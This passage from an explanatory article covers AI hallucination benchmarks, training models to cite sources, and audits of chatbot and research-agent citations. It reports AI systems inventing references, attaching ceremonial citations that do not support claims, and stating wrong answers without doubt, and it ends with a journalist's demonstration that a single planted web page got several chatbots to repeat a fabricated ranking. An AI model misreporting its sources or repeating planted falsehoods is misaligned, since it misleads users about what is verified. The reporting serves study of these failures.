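Real users rarely state a penalty for mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests have the advantage of matching this. A model could learn to be careful only when a penalty is stated. Evaluators could check for this by also asking questions without a stated penalty and scoring the answers by the likely harm of a mistake, although that harm is hard to agree on. A developer could instead put a default confidence threshold in the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question.

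### Results on obscure questions in late 2026

The best-known current test with an error penalty comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues, introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.5. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 gave the most correct answers but came third on the main score because of its errors.

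Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table shows how three Claude models scored, using results from Artificial Analysis (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test of 3,000 questions that dropped the questions most models could already answer. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores.

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
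|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5 but added about as many wrong answers as right ones, which left its net score unchanged. Fable 5.2 looks like a real improvement, because it scored much higher on the revised test, where most models score lower than on the original. It leads the revised test in both accuracy and net score.

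Google's models lead on hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct. The rate is 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, while the figures in the table imply about 57% for Fable 5.2. So when the Gemini models don't give a fully correct answer, they nearly always decline or give a partial one, whereas Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

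The better behaviour depends on the penalty for errors. If each error subtracted 9 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 108 = −29, which is worse than the zero it would get by declining every question. With the same penalty, a model with a 4% hallucination rate would score above zero if it got more than about 27% of the questions right. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the penalty were included in the question.

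A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, either. The third-lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model far smaller than the Gemini ones.

Artificial Analysis now counts whether models abstain instead of answering wrongly in its overall ranking. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the revised test makes up 10% of the ranking's score, and the share of non-correct responses that aren't hallucinations makes up another 5%. This gives developers a reason to train models to abstain, but the formula can also lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, which contributes 10.04 points to its score. Turning one abstention into a correct answer would reduce this to 10.00. The extra correct answer adds 0.1 points for accuracy, but it also leaves fewer non-correct responses,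 so the same 12 errors make up a larger share of them.

None of these tests measures how many training documents state each answer. The questions are difficult and specialized, but many of the answers probably appear in several papers or manuals. Models may well do worse on facts found in only one newsletter.

### What cautious models withhold

One objection to this caution is that it does the most harm where sources are rare. If a model declines to name the capital of France, the user can easily find it elsewhere, but a user who asks when the footbridge opened may never find out, because the newsletter may be offline or hard to search. A model that learned the date could be the only practical way to find it.

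In ordinary conditions, GPT-5-mini didn't answer 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions. When told to guess, it answered nearly all of them. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. By the threshold rule, giving those extra answers would be worthwhile only if an error did less than about a tenth as much harm as a correct answer did good.

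The agreement check was less well targeted. Roughly a fifth (GPT-5) to a third (Gemini 3 Pro) of the answers it suppressed were correct. That loss is substantial, but at a penalty of 1 the avoided errors still outweighed it for every model. These figures come from general factual questions, so the share could be higher or lower for single-source facts.

The objection is also partly right about value. If a correct answer is worth V points instead of 1, and an error loses L points, the confidence threshold for answering becomes L/(V + L). Suppose the footbridge's date is worth 2 points because the user can't get it elsewhere. With an error penalty of 3, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.6. But an error about a single-source fact may also do more harm, because the user has no other page to check it against. If the penalty doubles as well, the threshold returns to 0.75.

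Hedging can keep much of the value that declining would lose. A model could reply, "I think it opened in 1958, but I'm not sure. A local newsletter or the county archive might confirm it." That gives the user a lead, and it is honest if the model is right about 60% of the time when it uses such wording. Hedging works less well for users who ignore warnings, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding a doubtful answer may be better for them. A user who copies "1958" into a local history without the caveat would create a second document that states the date, based only on the model's guess.

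## Naming the source from memory

A model that correctly dates the footbridge at Pell Creek to 1958 may still be unable to name the Tenney County newsletter as its source. Ordinary training does little to teach a model to connect a fact with its source. Researchers have trained models to do this, with partial success on small collections of documents. Without that training, a model asked for a reference often produces one that is partly or wholly false.

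### Why the source goes missing

A newsletter usually prints its title at the top and the writer's name once, perhaps several paragraphs from the sentence about the bridge. In pretraining, the model has to predict that "the work of a local carpenter" follows "opened in 1958", and being able to name the newsletter doesn't help with that. The title may help it predict the article that follows, but this teaches a link from the source to the fact. To tell a user where the date came from, the model needs the opposite link, and the reversal curse suggests that it may not learn one from the other. Similarly, GPT-2 could reproduce code without its authorship notice.

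Data preparation can make this worse. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, so the title nearest the bridge sentence may belong to the next document. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, found that packing severely hurt a model's ability to cite, because the model linked sources to facts from neighbouring documents. They had to stop the model from using text across document boundaries. Many web pages also have a poor title or none at all.

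Someone with the training data can search it for the source with outside tools, but the model has only its weights.

### Attaching an identifier to each document

Khalifa and colleagues built 100,000 short documents about invented people, with details such as birthdays, universities and employers. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. Every document had an identifier made from its subjects' surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

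Their method, source-aware training, has two steps. The researchers first continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion weights on all the documents, with the identifiers inserted. The data held three versions of each document, with the sentences in different orders, and the model made 10 passes over it, so it was trained on each fact roughly 30 times. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and give the identifier of the supporting document, using only half of the documents. The test questions came from the other half, whose identifiers had appeared in pretraining but not in fine-tuning.

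Placing the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of the document, worked poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model then linked the identifier to the whole document instead of to each fact. Placing it after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and gave the right identifier for 47.3% of those, or about 42% of all the questions. But this added about 80% more text to the training data and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English.

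An identifier at the end of the document could also work if the model recited the rest of the document between its answer and the identifier. This avoids the extra training text, but the model would have to reproduce much of the newsletter article to name it.

Another experiment separated knowing a fact from knowing its source. Copying facts into other, randomly chosen documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. Citations improved only when the model trained on reordered versions of the same document. Documents with more facts were also harder to cite, so a model may have trouble citing a newsletter that covers a bridge, a bake sale and a school board election.

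The experiment was a proof of concept that used a small model and documents that all followed the same templates. The software also restricted the model's output to existing identifiers, so the model could name the wrong document but could not make one up.

### Citing real documents by title

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on more realistic text. Their collection of about 390 million tokens combined Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents written after the models' original training. They used titles as identifiers, and a language model wrote new ones where titles were missing, poor or duplicated. Again, the models could cite only titles in the collection.

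Simply adding the title to the end of each stretch of text, which the researchers call passive indexing, did little. Their alternative, active indexing, uses a language model to generate extra training text of two kinds:

- Questions that name a document and ask about its contents. For the newsletter, one might be "According to the Tenney County newsletter, who built the footbridge at Pell Creek?"
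- Questions that draw on several related documents, with answers that cite a title after each statement. These give the model practice in going from a fact to its source.

The extra text was about seven times the size of the original collection. The models trained on it for three passes, then on a smaller set of examples that taught them to answer questions with citations. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights.

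| Training before the citation examples | Scientific papers | Invented documents | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.9% | 20.0% |
| Title at the end of each stretch of text | 2.4% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Title after each fact | 2.5% | 2.5% | 20.5% |
| Active indexing | 32.6% | 24.4% | 30.9% |

Each question about the scientific papers and the invented documents had one designated source, which the model almost never named correctly without active indexing. It did fairly well on Wikipedia with no special training, partly because it had already memorized many of the titles and partly because a Wikipedia title is often just the name of the thing in question. A county newsletter has neither advantage. The Wikipedia scoring is also more lenient, since it accepts any cited document that supports the statement.

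In a check on the invented documents, the model cited a document other than the designated source in 7% of answers, but that document also supported the answer, so the table slightly understates the model's success. In another 6.2% of cases, the model cited the right document but gave the wrong answer.

Larger models did better. With active indexing, accuracy on the invented documents rose from 10.5% for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to 30.8% for one with 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion reached 36.2%. But size alone wasn't enough, since GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for its answers about the scientific papers and 0.0 for its citations. GPT-4.1 was at somewhat of a disadvantage in that comparison, because the researchers couldn't restrict it to the list of titles.

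A model can also memorize a document's title but fail to cite it when answering a question. After extra passes of passive indexing on the invented documents, the Qwen model picked the right title 74.6% of the time when given the full document, but only 6.0% of the time when given just a question and its own answer. Active indexing raised these figures to 95.2% and 54.2%. So repeating the newsletter with its name attached would probably teach a model to name the newsletter when shown its text, but not to cite it for the bridge's date.

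Some of the errors would be hard for a reader to spot. When asked about a basketball season in Copenhagen, a model gave the correct date of the last game but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which doesn't mention it. Huang and colleagues also found errors they call title lures, where the model picks a title that sounds relevant. A model could cite an encyclopedia entry on Tenney County in the same way. But the model wasn't only matching titles to topics. When it trained on the invented documents alone, 46.7% of its citations were correct, and about 40% were correct even when many other titles looked more relevant than the right one.

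Few researchers have worked on this problem. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on generating text with evidence and identifies only 25 approaches that rely on a model's memory. Most of these (72%) were only tests of existing models, and about seven were attempts to improve them.

### References to well-known and obscure papers

Scholarly references show what happens without this training, because anyone can check them and citation counts roughly indicate how often each paper appears in training data. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then checked all 100 references by hand. Among references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). References to papers with more than about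 1,000 citations were often nearly word-perfect.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), a follow-up analysis of the same 100 references, found that 15 were completely correct, 68 had some errors and 17 were to papers that don't exist. Titles and first authors became accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals started to improve only at around 1,000 citations. A statistical fit put the midpoint of the change from invention to recall at about 90 citations, whereas an article in a county newsletter probably has none.

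GPT-4.1 can still get references wrong for papers above the 1,000-citation threshold. The published averages imply that only about 12 of the 49 references in the more-cited half were completely correct. One faulty reference was to a paper with 19,612 citations, whose title the model had apparently blended with those of similar works. The model also got the year wrong about as often for famous papers as for obscure ones. Niimi suggests that it guesses the year from when a topic was popular, but the prompt may have caused these errors. It asked for recent papers and included a template dated 2023, and all four faulty references that Niimi compares in detail with the real papers are dated 2023.

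The study covered one model and one field. It also required the model to return five references in a fixed format with no explanation, which Niimi says effectively ruled out "I don't know". The model could leave uncertain fields blank, but it could not list fewer than five papers. The 17% rate of invention therefore comes from a test that required an answer, and it could be lower if the model were allowed to abstain.

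Newer models are also less reliable on papers they are less likely to remember, even when they can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for full references to 931 papers, giving them each paper's title and lead author. About half of the references (50.9%) were completely correct. The models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them too new for the models to have learned.

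### Invented references in published papers

Some false references get past both authors and reviewers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). They used software to extract about 740,000 references and flag those whose titles matched nothing in several databases, then checked the flagged ones by hand. They found at least one nonexistent reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%).

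These figures are a lower bound, partly because the search focused on references to papers from those conferences or the preprint site arXiv. But Sakai and colleagues warn against blaming every case on an author's use of a language model, since the author may have copied the false reference from a search engine or reference manager.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had a similar problem in 2025. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 accepted papers and found 100 false references in 53 of them. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of these references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four others gave a working link or identifier that led to a different paper, so checking only that the link worked would not have revealed the error.

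One of the 100 false references also appeared in an early version of another paper, and later versions of that paper corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the reference from the early version and repeated it. If so, the model accurately recalled an error in its training data. The authors could instead have copied the reference themselves.

Neither count measures how often models invent references. The papers include only the invented references that people failed to catch, and nobody recorded which tools the authors used or whether those tools could search.

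### Telling memory from the prompt

When a prompt contains documents, a model may answer from them or from memory. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity which source it was using. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether the model could supply a name from each one without seeing the passage. They removed the name from the passages where it could, so that the model had to rely on memory, and left the name in the others, so that the model had to get it from the prompt.

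On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probes had macro-F1 scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect and both kinds of answer count equally. Classifiers that used only the passage's wording scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains only part of the result. When an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer, the best probe scored only 0.724.

Such methods may not detect which source the model used. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) tested this by changing a detail, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original detail must have relied on memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still cited a retrieved passage, about the same rate as for claims that did come from the passages.

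Abbas and colleagues then compared ten ways of detecting these cases without having the model answer the question again. They concluded that even the best signal measured what the model knew, not what it used. Brink and colleagues argue that their probe detects more than whether the model knew the fact, because it attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt when a model could have used either source. But nobody knows which source the model used in those cases, so the figure can't show that the probe was right.

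Even a perfect probe of this kind wouldn't identify the newsletter, because it has only two possible results, and "memory" covers everything in the training data. Picking out one document from the 3.2 billion that OLMoTrace searches would take about 32 yes-or-no answers, and the probe provides one. The probe could still help show when a citation needs checking, for example if a model cites a web page for the bridge's date but the probe indicates memory.

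### What a model can say about the footbridge

A model can be confident about the year but not the newsletter's name, so the name should have to pass the same confidence threshold as any other fact. That threshold is 75% if naming the wrong source does three times as much harm as naming the right one does good. The table applies it to a model that is already confident enough to give the year.

| Confidence that the Tenney County newsletter reported it | Confidence that some local publication did | What the model can say about the source |
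|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | "I believe the Tenney County newsletter reported this." |
| 40% | 85% | "I think this was in a local publication, but I can't recall which one." |
| 10% | 50% | "I can't recall where this comes from." |

By this standard, models should rarely name an obscure source from memory. Even with active indexing, models working from their own answers picked the designated source no more than about half the time in the tests above. A model would need to know which of its citations were correct, and the experiments don't show that it could. Comparing repeated answers might help, but a model can give the same wrong title each time, especially if the title sounds relevant.

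A false source may also do more harm than a false date. It can make a guess look checked, send the user looking for an article that doesn't exist, or credit the wrong writer. A developer could reasonably require a model to be more confident before naming a source than before giving a date.

A model that can't name its source can still suggest where to look. It can honestly say "A local newsletter or the county archive might have this" at almost any level of confidence, because it isn't claiming to remember either one. It should say "I read this in a local newsletter" only if it is confident enough that it remembers the source.

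Even when a model is sure of the source's name, it should write "The Tenney County newsletter reported this" rather than "I learned this from the Tenney County newsletter." A user can check the first statement against the newsletter, but the model has no record of where it learned the date to support the second. It may have picked the date up from a copy on a tourist site, or guessed it from articles about other footbridges.

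## Looking up the source and citing it correctly

A model that can search the web doesn't have to remember when the footbridge at Pell Creek opened or which newsletter reported it, because it can open the newsletter's page and find both there. But the search has to find that one page among billions, and by then the page may be offline or a larger site may have copied it. Audits of commercial systems have found citations to dead links, to pages that don't support the claim, and to copies instead of originals.

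### From the question to the citation

A model that searches goes through six steps, and each can fail.

1. The model writes a query. If it searches for "old footbridges in Tenney County", it leaves out "Pell Creek", the most distinctive words in the question, and may miss the newsletter.
2. The search engine looks through its index of pages that its crawler, a program that visits websites, has collected. The newsletter won't be there if its publisher blocks the crawler or took the page down too early.
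3. The engine ranks the matching pages and returns the top few. A tourist site that copied the article may push the newsletter off the list.
4. The model reads the pages. It may pick up the date of a different bridge from the same article.
5. The model writes its answer. It may add a detail from memory that none of the pages contain.
6. The model attaches citations. It may link the newsletter to a claim the article doesn't make, or produce a link to a page that never existed.

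If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work only about 53% of the time. A search for the capital of France can miss one page without harm because thousands of others give the same answer, but a single-source fact may not appear on any other page.

Getting the details of a citation right is often harder than finding the right page. Rao and Callison-Burch tested models on research references. The models searched for over 97% of the newest papers but did worst on them. Across all the papers, 1,372 references had at least one error. Of these, 895 had only one or two wrong or missing details, and 14 clearly described a different paper.

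### Citation precision and recall

Evaluators measure citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they accompany, and citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Suppose a chatbot makes three claims about the footbridge and gives four citations.

| Claim | Page cited | Does the page support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1958. | Newsletter article | Yes |
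| It opened in 1958. | County tourism home page | No, it doesn't mention the bridge. |
| Orrin Haskett built it. | Newsletter article | Yes |
| It was the county's first footbridge. | Hiking guide | No, it only gives directions. |

Two of the four citations support their claims, and two of the three claims have support:

precision = 2/4 = 50%

recall = 2/3 ≈ 67%

Dropping the tourism page would raise precision to 67% and leave recall unchanged. Also dropping the claim about the first footbridge and its citation would bring both to 100%. A chatbot could also reach 100% precision by making all three claims and citing the newsletter once, for the year, but its recall would be only 33%.

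Some claims can only be supported by citing two pages. For example, "The bridge opened four years after the flood" might need the 1958 newsletter for the opening and another page for the 1954 flood. Neither page supports the claim alone, so a strict count would give neither citation credit. An evaluator can avoid this by accepting any citation that supplies a necessary part of the evidence.

Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports on an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. One claim in nine had no support in the cited sources, which corresponds to a recall of about 89%.

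Neither measure checks whether the newsletter is right or whether the page is the original. A tourist site that copied the article would get the same score as the newsletter.

### Support and origin

A citation can support a claim without showing where the model got it. Suppose a model answers "1958" from memory, and software then finds the newsletter and adds a link. A user can follow the link to check the year, but the model didn't use that page to answer.

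Schreieder and colleagues classify citation methods by when the evidence arrives. Of the 126 methods that use outside documents, 58% retrieve them before the model writes, 18% retrieve them afterwards, and 4% retrieve them while it writes. In the other 20%, the user supplies the documents.

Searching for a source after answering is riskier when the answer is wrong. If a model has written 1962 and searches for "Pell Creek footbridge 1962", the results will favour pages that contain that number, perhaps including an article about another bridge. Searching without the year is more likely to find the newsletter and reveal the mistake.

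Retrieving documents first doesn't guarantee that the model uses them, either. If the newsletter had corrected the bridge's year to 1957, a model that had memorized the old article might still answer 1958 and cite the corrected page.

You can't tell from a log of the pages a model visited whether it copied a detail from one of them or reconstructed it from memory. In the test of research references, GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per reference. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell which had happened, because the developers' interfaces don't show this.

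A user who only wants to check a date needs a page that supports it, even if the model got the date elsewhere. But a developer who wants the model's answers to change when its sources change needs to know that the model is using the page to answer.

### Audits of news answers

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a test that closely resembles the search for a sole source. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported in March 2025 that researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight chatbots with search, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They ran 1,600 queries in all. A Google search for each excerpt returned the original article among the first three results.

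Overall, the chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

People rarely ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers had also blocked the chatbots' crawlers, which could explain a failure to find the article, but a chatbot could still have reported that failure.

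A larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union published with the BBC in October 2025, used questions that audiences had asked. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

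Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, such as crediting a broadcaster without linking to its reporting. The test may have encouraged this, because every question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster in its text without linking to the broadcaster's material.

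Extra links can also make an answer look better researched than it is. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. One of the unused pages was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that don't support the claims.

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) examined how AI models use Canadian journalism. According to Local News Initiative's *Researchers document AI firms' pilfering of news sites* (2026), the audit calls leaving out sources a "design choice", since the companies can name them. Bridgman also suggested that the links chatbots do provide may mostly be a "credibility building exercise".

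### Audits of research agents

Research agents run many searches and write long reports, so they give users far more links to check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from the answers that two agents and eight models with search gave to 100 research questions. All of these systems were released by 2025. When a link failed, the researchers looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed.

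| System | Links per question | Failed links | Failed links with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Together, the agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the models with search. But Gemini's agent accounts for most of that difference, and OpenAI's agent did better than the average search model. About 65% of the OpenAI agent's failed links led to pages that had once existed, which suggests it found them through an outdated index.

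Rao and colleagues also checked 168,021 links from three models answering questions in 32 academic and professional fields. The failure rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

The method is less reliable for obscure pages. If the county deleted the newsletter's page before the Wayback Machine saved it, a correct link would count as invented. A working link also doesn't show that the page supports the claim, so these audits don't measure precision or recall.

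Automated audits can also produce false alarms. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers were untraceable. A reader's question led to a new audit, and the revised version withdrew the result. If software drops a space when extracting references from a PDF, a real identifier can look invented.

### When the citation leads to a copy

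Several citations in the Tow Center test pointed to copies of articles instead of the originals. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of *Texas Tribune* articles on other sites in three of ten queries, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. The free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy once. ChatGPT cited a *USA Today* article on Yahoo News, although *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler. In an earlier Tow Center study, described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers*, ChatGPT linked to a site that had copied an entire *New York Times* article without credit.

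These examples suggest that systems may cite a copy because it is on a large site that ranks higher than the original publisher, or because a crawler can reach only the copy. The examples don't establish how often this happens.

Readers may also have to follow a citation through several documents to reach the original report. In one answer in the EBU study, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page but didn't link to it. The page credited "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in its ChatGPT answers were from Wikipedia. The study suggests that a copyright lawsuit by Canadian news organizations against OpenAI may explain this reliance on Wikipedia.

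A model that counts copies as separate sources will also overstate the evidence for a single-source fact.

When the original isn't available, the model can name it and link to the copy: "According to the Tenney County newsletter, as reprinted on the county tourism site." It shouldn't guess the newsletter's web address, because that would mean citing a page it hasn't opened.

Preprints raise a similar problem, since the same paper may later appear in a journal. Among the quantum computing papers that Rao and Callison-Burch first sampled, 44.8% had both a preprint and a journal version. A measurement can change between versions, so the model should cite the one the number came from.

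### Checking the citation

When a model finds the footbridge's opening year on a single page, the model or a person reviewing its answer can check the citation in five steps.

1. Open the page. If it is offline, look for an archived copy. If neither is available, don't cite the page as evidence.
2. Match the claim. Find the sentence that gives the year and make sure it refers to this bridge. Check the builder's name separately.
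3. Find the earliest version. Search for an unusual phrase, such as "a local carpenter named Orrin Haskett", and compare the dates, bylines and credits on the pages that contain it. A credit to another publication is better evidence than a date, which may only show when a site posted its copy.
4. Cite the earliest version if it opens and contains the claim. Otherwise, name it and link to the copy. If the publisher has since corrected the article, cite the correction.
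5. Look for a second source. Leave 1958 out of the query so that pages giving another year can appear. If no independent source turns up, tell the user.

Software can do part of this. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and had them use it to correct their answers to 435 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of failed links fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. The other two models also ended below 1% by this measure, although GPT-5.1's rate of invented links was 1.8% in a separate breakdown. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

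The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers tried 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or accessible to a person. A model that is blocked from a page hasn't read it, but shouldn't treat the page as invented.

Checking seems to work better as a separate pass after the model has written its answer. Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise their finished references against records from publishers and databases, which raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the correct details, compared with 4.8% when models searched and consulted the records in one process. A county newsletter probably has no such record, so the model would have to compare its answer with the page itself.

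A model that finds no second source should word that result carefully. In the EBU study, ChatGPT wrongly claimed that the German broadcaster ZDF had no information on the World Cup. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A model that finds only the newsletter can avoid both mistakes by reporting the result of its search: "The Tenney County newsletter dates the footbridge to 1958 and names Orrin Haskett as its builder. I found no second source for either detail."

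## Judging whether a lone source is right

A model can quote the Tenney County newsletter accurately and still give the wrong year for the footbridge at Pell Creek, because the newsletter may be wrong. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of recalling the year the newsletter printed, and the newsletter had a 95% chance of printing the right year. The model's answer is then true about 86% of the time. The model should compare this 86% with its confidence threshold for answering, but a tester who grades answers against the newsletter measures only the 90% chance of accurate recall.

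### One report, a second report and a copy

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a report should change the odds on a claim:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose the newsletter also called the Pell Creek bridge the oldest footbridge in the county. If the county has ten old footbridges and there is no other evidence about their ages, the odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Suppose the newsletter was 20 times more likely to make the claim if it was true than if it was false. The odds then become 20 to 9, a probability of 20/29, or about 69%.

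| Evidence that the bridge is the oldest | Likelihood ratio of the added report | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The newsletter | 20 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| The newsletter and an equally strong independent survey | 20 | 400 to 9 | 98% |
| The newsletter and a tourist site that copied it | 1 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| The newsletter and a reprint by an editor who catches half of all errors | 2 | 40 to 9 | 82% |

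The tourist site would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Fifty such copies would still leave the probability at 69%. The survey counts as full additional evidence only if the surveyor found the answer independently. Even two writers who have never read each other's work may not be independent, since both can rely on the same mistaken plaque.

One newsletter can be much better evidence for the year a bridge opened than for the claim that it is "the oldest in the county." If the bridge is equally likely to have opened in any of 100 years, the odds on 1958 start at 1 to 99. A newsletter that gets the year wrong could print any of 99 wrong years, so it would seldom print 1958 by mistake. If it gets dates right 95% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, the likelihood ratio is 1,881, and the probability of 1958 rises from 1% to 95%. Local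 pride makes a false "oldest in the county" more likely than other errors, so the same calculation doesn't apply to that claim.

### How repetition passes for confirmation

In 2025 the journal *Medicine* published a case report of "Tin Man syndrome" in a man who supposedly had his heart in his abdomen and no symptoms. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that critics believed the images came from a satirical 2015 paper about a condition of the same name. The journal retracted the report a week after that coverage, and the author admitted it was fake, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*. Until then, anyone searching for the condition could have found both papers and mistaken the later one for confirmation of the earlier one.

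Repetition easily misleads language models. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables, each attributed to an invented source, that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. The models generally chose information from government agencies over information from newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

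Showing the social media user's table twice reversed this preference in every model. The average shift was 30 percentage points, even though both copies named the same user. Attributing the copies to different users produced a shift of 34 points, but naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6. The models therefore responded mostly to the repeated text, which adds no evidence, and very little to the second user.

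Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility together cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. These models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a model that can reason before answering might do better.

### The hot-dog champion

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested whether one web page could plant a falsehood in chatbots' answers. He described the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his little-visited personal website and ranked himself first. The others on the list were invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to appear. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, his article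 credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, which doesn't exist.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Google's two systems took their text almost word for word from Germain's page. Claude didn't repeat the claim, though Gizmodo points out that Claude may only have been slower to find it.

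Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, the AI Overview reported that several officers had "gained attention" for hula-hooping. One was "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, supposedly known for directing traffic while spinning three hoops.

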